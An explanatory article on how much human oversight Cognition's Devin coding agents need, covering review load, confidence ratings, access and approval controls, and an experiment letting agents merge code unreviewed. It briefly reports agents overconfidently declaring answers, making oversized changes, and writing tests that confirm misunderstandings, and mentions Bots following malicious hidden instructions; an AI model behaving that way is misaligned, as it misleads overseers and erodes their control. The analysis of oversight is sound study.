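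For now, Cognition's own experience gives Sobo some support. The notes to Latent Space's episode with Yan and Murray warn that letting agents merge code without review breaks down after about two weeks. Wu told TBPN that once writing code became easy, the new bottlenecks were understanding code bases, reviewing and testing. At least the first two usually involve reading.

Wu also came close to Sobo's position when he launched Devin Desktop. Wu and Wang (2026) wrote in *Devin Desktop and the multi-agent future of software engineering*, "The IDE still matters to serious developers". They explained that some work needs an engineer to inspect the code and make the last edit personally. Six days earlier, their company had credited agents with all the code its engineers committed. They were also asking Windsurf's users to accept an agent board as their default screen, so they had a reason to reassure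 those users about the editor behind it. Still, the statement fits Wu's forecast that the IDE would last until about 2028. He and Sobo disagree about what happens after that.

Zed created the Agent Client Protocol, the standard that lets other companies' agents run in Devin Desktop, because Sobo wanted agents to compete while Zed concentrated on the interface where people read and edit code. Cognition adopted the protocol and designed Devin Desktop to show a task board before the code. Cognition's commit figures can't show who was right about that choice, because they measure who wrote the code rather than who reads it. A better measure would be how often engineers click through from the board to the editor, and how long they stay there.

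## What does the human still do once an agent has the task?

In *Devin 2.0 and the Future of SWE*, a June conference talk, Wu (2025) measured AI progress by how much work a system can do before a person has to step in. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, might write a few acceptable words before it needed steering. Later models could write lines of code, then whole functions, then changes that would take an engineer hours. By this measure, a person still steps in, but the agent does more work between interventions.

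Wu cited estimates that the length of coding tasks AI can complete doubles every 70 days, compared with about seven months for tasks in general. He took this to mean four to six doublings a year, or a 16- to 64-fold increase, and forecast the same growth over the next twelve months. But these estimates don't count human interventions. According to the conference's write-up, related research by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures how long a person would need for tasks that an agent completes at a set success rate, usually 50 percent.

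That is different from how long the agent runs, since Devin might finish a four-hour job in 20 minutes or work on it all night. It also doesn't measure how long an engineer can safely stay away, because an agent that completes half of all four-hour tasks fails the other half.

Wu gave an example in which the engineer closely watches 10 to 20 percent of a task and Devin does the rest alone. These proportions were illustrative, but if they held, one engineer could supervise at most five to ten agents, even with perfect scheduling. Cognition later said that the best engineers were running dozens. With 24 agents, each would get about 4 percent of the engineer's time, so either the agents needed much less watching by then or the engineers were watching less than they should.

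A fixed share also becomes more work as tasks grow. Ten to 20 percent of a one-hour run is 6 to 12 minutes, but the same share of a 16-hour run is about one and a half to three hours. Agents free up attention only if the share falls as tasks get longer.

### Where Wu keeps a person

Wu gives people four jobs: choosing the goal, settling the design, answering the agent when it is unsure, and reviewing the result.

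The first two overlap, because people often don't know exactly what they want when they start. Wu's example in the talk was better error handling. Somebody has to list the ways a program can fail and decide what should happen in each case, and a short prompt can't include decisions that nobody has made. His solution was to plan the change with Devin first, as in the feature example he later gave Shipper.

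The third job depends on the agent asking for help at the right times. In May 2025, Cognition added confidence ratings to Devin to show users how sure it was about a task. In June, Wu said that Devin, when working through a backlog of tickets, had to distinguish between being confident enough to proceed and being uncertain enough to ask a person for clarification or approval.

Such a rating is useful only if it is accurate. If Devin finishes 95 of every 100 tasks it rates as high-confidence, an engineer can leave those tasks alone and concentrate on the others. If it finishes only 60, an engineer who relies on the rating will neglect 40 tasks that needed attention.

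Coding agents have been overconfident in at least one kind of work. In *Introducing Devin Oncall*, Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote that until the past year, agents investigating failures in live systems were too eager to declare that they had the answer. The agents also made large code changes when returning to the previous version would have been enough. An agent that wrongly concludes it has the answer has no reason to ask for help. The post introduced a product meant to overcome these faults, but Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues had built such tools themselves and admitted that their earlier work had needed elaborate workarounds.

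Engineers also teach the agent. If someone corrects the way Devin uses Git, Devin offers to remember the correction, and the person approves or rejects the new memory. Yan told Latent Space that roughly 95 percent of Devin's memories come from such suggestions, because few people want to write instructions. A careless approval can affect colleagues too. Someone who once asked for a draft pull request may not want every colleague to get drafts from then on.

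Cognition's own benchmark supports Wu's view that people are still needed. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) says that models struggle to infer what users intend, respect unstated constraints, and anticipate the long-term consequences of their changes, "forcing human intervention". The benchmark scores solutions against detailed criteria for whether a project should accept them, and gives zero to any solution that fails an essential one. The best model in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5 percent. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1 percent for its newer Claude Fable 5.2.

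Opus 5.5 scored 54.6 percent on the previous version, whose reference solutions changed far fewer lines. The new version also had stricter criteria, so the drop doesn't show how much harder larger tasks are. Cognition benefits when people believe that models need a good product around them, but it sells autonomous agents, so it has less to gain from saying that people keep having to step in.

Wu has compared the change in an engineer's job to a bricklayer becoming an architect. The comparison fits the first two jobs on his list. But somebody on a building site also checks the wiring before the plasterers cover it, because a final inspection would miss some faults. Wu's list includes no similar check partway through the work, unless the agent asks for help.

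### What people control in a Devin Bot

That gap matters more with Devin Bots, which can run a project for weeks. Wu described them to Shao as a step toward self-driving software, and added that "it's always up to the human where we're driving to". The controls mostly limit what the Bot can access and how much it can spend.

Administrators choose which code repositories and tools each Bot can use. Cognition runs the Bots on separate cloud computers, away from the passwords and keys on engineers' laptops. Network controls are meant to stop a Bot from sending data to the wrong place, even if it follows malicious instructions hidden in something it reads. A Bot can also have its own budget, which limits how much of the customer's money it can spend repeating work without making progress. A budget does little to prevent harmful actions that cost almost nothing, such as deleting a table of customer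 records.

Customers also decide what a Bot may do without approval. Since 12 November 2026, they have been able to set each tool connected through MCP (Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking AI models to other software) to "Allow", "Needs approval" or "Block", according to release notes from Cognition (2026). A cautious company might let its agents read tickets, require approval before they edit a customer's account, and block payments.

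Bots can also create automations, which start work on a schedule or in response to an event. Cognition lets customers approve these automatically, but administrators of large accounts can require a person to approve each one before the Bot saves it. This setting matters more than most because approving an automation also approves work the Bot will start later, when nobody may be paying attention.

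Such triggers already replace the person who used to assign the task. Rachleff and colleagues reported that at Reducto, a customer of Devin Oncall, Devin responds first to most engineering alerts and often fixes medium-severity problems, or writes and tests a fix, before it pages an engineer. They also reported that Devin handled half of all incidents from start to finish at the investment platform AngelList. In those cases people chose the goal months earlier, when they decided which alerts Devin should handle. Cognition selected these customers for a launch announcement, so their results show what is possible but may not be typical.

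An engineer can still check on an agent while it works. According to Cognition, when one Devin manages others, each has its own link, which an engineer can use to inspect its work or send it a message. But on 13 November 2026 the company changed its session screen so that the workspace tabs no longer opened on their own as Devin worked. By default, the screen instead lists the products of the session, such as pull requests and previews, in a narrow strip beside the chat, and an engineer can click any of them to open it.

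### Can a person review a migration in five minutes?

Wu's figure of five minutes to review an agent's pull request was for migrations, which are a favorable case because the same rules apply to file after file and a program can check much of the result.

Even so, five minutes per pull request can add up. In his June talk, Wu used the example of a migration across 10,000 files. If Devin submits one pull request per file, reviewing them takes 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks for one person. That is still a large saving if each file would have taken an hour to change by hand. If Devin puts 20 files in each pull request, the total drops to about 42 hours, but the reviewer then has only 15 seconds per file, which means looking at a sample and trusting the tests for the rest.

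The best independent evidence on what happens to review comes from a 2026 paper. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave engineers twelve months to double the number of pull requests they merged. The company shared its data but took no part in the analysis.

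The researchers compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. This helps separate the effect of AI from anything that affected the whole company. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use.

The company reached its target in the tenth month, but in their main estimate, the researchers attribute only a 1.46-fold increase to AI at April 2026 levels of use. Using two stricter methods, they estimated average effects since adoption of about 14 and 18 percent, neither clearly different from zero. Adopting AI raised output more in newer code, by 44 percent in repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically uncertain 12 percent in older ones.

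Meanwhile, the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Much of the reviewing moved to AI.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests that at least one other person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
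| Pull requests that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The share of pull requests with no human reviewer rose from 11 to 32 percent. Because the total number of pull requests also grew, the number that nobody but the author had looked at rose roughly ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

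These figures don't measure how long a review took, so they can't confirm or refute Wu's number. They do suggest that reviewers give each change less attention when there is more code to review. Five minutes may therefore be a realistic estimate of how long people will spend on a review and still be too short to find the problems.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence in Wu's favor because it suggests that a company can produce much more code with thinner human review and avoid a sudden drop in quality. But bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while total pull requests per developer grew 1.8-fold, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones. Their data also don't measure what the additional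 code was worth.

The developers mostly used Cursor and Claude Code, which are closer to the synchronous end of Wu's spectrum than Devin is, so many developers had probably seen at least some of the work as the agent did it. If Devin writes a change alone and nobody reviews it, no person has seen it.

### Two weeks without review

Cognition has tried removing review completely. Yan told Latent Space that the company's engineers had built whole products by letting agents add to one another's code and merge every change automatically. They wanted to see how long this could go on before the code was so bad that they would rather start again. With the best models of December 2025, it took about two weeks.

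By then even changing the color of a button was difficult. The agents had implemented the same button in ten places with small variations, so an agent asked to change it would miss one or get the shade slightly wrong. Each version may have looked fine in its own pull request, and only someone who knew about the other nine could see the problem.

Murray sees a similar process at the companies he advises, where he says a code base "regresses to your worst engineer". An engineer who doesn't check the agent's work lets a clumsy pattern into the code. Agents then copy the pattern as if it were the company's convention, until there are a dozen functions for formatting a date. He recommends regular cleanups, by people or by software, to find and remove the duplicates.

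The company that He and colleagues studied doubled its output over ten months without a rise in reverts. That doesn't necessarily contradict the two weeks, because people there still reviewed two-thirds of the changes, and AI reviewed most of them. Reverts are also a poor way to detect the kind of decay Yan described, since people don't usually undo a working change for being the tenth version of a button.

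Yan's result is informal because the engineers used their own judgment to decide when the code had become unbearable. Newer models may also work longer before reaching that point. His remedy was to review code along the way, but he didn't say a person had to do it, and Cognition also sells an AI code reviewer. Still, he was describing a failure of his own company's agents, which makes the account easier to believe.

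### When nobody watches the middle

Wu relies on testing, restricted access and escalation to make up for the missing supervision. Each deals with a different risk.

In his talk, Wu said that an agent returning a complete pull request has to test its own changes, which takes more than being able to run the code. The agent must also choose the right things to test and recognize a good result. Testing catches code that doesn't work, but an agent that has misunderstood the task can easily write a test that confirms the misunderstanding. An engineer watching the agent's video of the product can notice that it does the wrong thing, but only in the situations the agent chose to record.

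Code can also pass its tests while solving the wrong problem. Yan told Latent Space that several friends building their own coding agents found file searches very slow and decided to build special search indexes, which he presumed was on AI's advice. When Cognition had the same problem, its infrastructure engineers found that the virtual machines were fetching files over a network during every search, and they replaced the file system. A custom index would have passed any test of search speed. The story makes Cognition look good, and the company would like others to buy an agent instead of building one, but it is a good example of a mistake that someone would need to catch before the work was finished.

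Restricted access limits the damage an agent can do outside the project. It can keep the agent out of the payroll database, but it can't prevent bad design in the repository the agent is supposed to change. Access controls matter most for actions that a final review can't reverse, such as sending a message to customers. The "Needs approval" setting brings a person back into the middle of the task for those actions, but the agent has to wait.

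That leaves escalation to catch poor decisions inside the project, and it works only when the agent recognizes that it should ask. Suppose an agent makes *n* decisions that the specification doesn't settle, and has an independent probability *q* of getting each one wrong without asking. The chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is 1 percent, that is about 10 percent for a task with ten decisions and 63 percent for a project with a hundred. Later work may build on the mistake for weeks before anyone reviews the result. An agent that is reliable enough for tickets may therefore be much less reliable on projects, even with the same model and controls.

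A company could estimate *q* by sampling finished work and counting the decisions its engineers would have made differently. Without that count, Wu's case for leaving the middle to the agent depends on an untested assumption that the agent asks often enough.

Swyx suggested to Yan and Murray that people could watch the middle selectively. An architect would set strict rules for how the parts of a program communicate, and a person would have to approve any change to those rules. Agents could do as they liked inside each part. This would limit how far a bad decision spreads without requiring anyone to read every line. It would not have prevented ten versions of a button inside a single part, but it would have made that part easier to throw away and rebuild.
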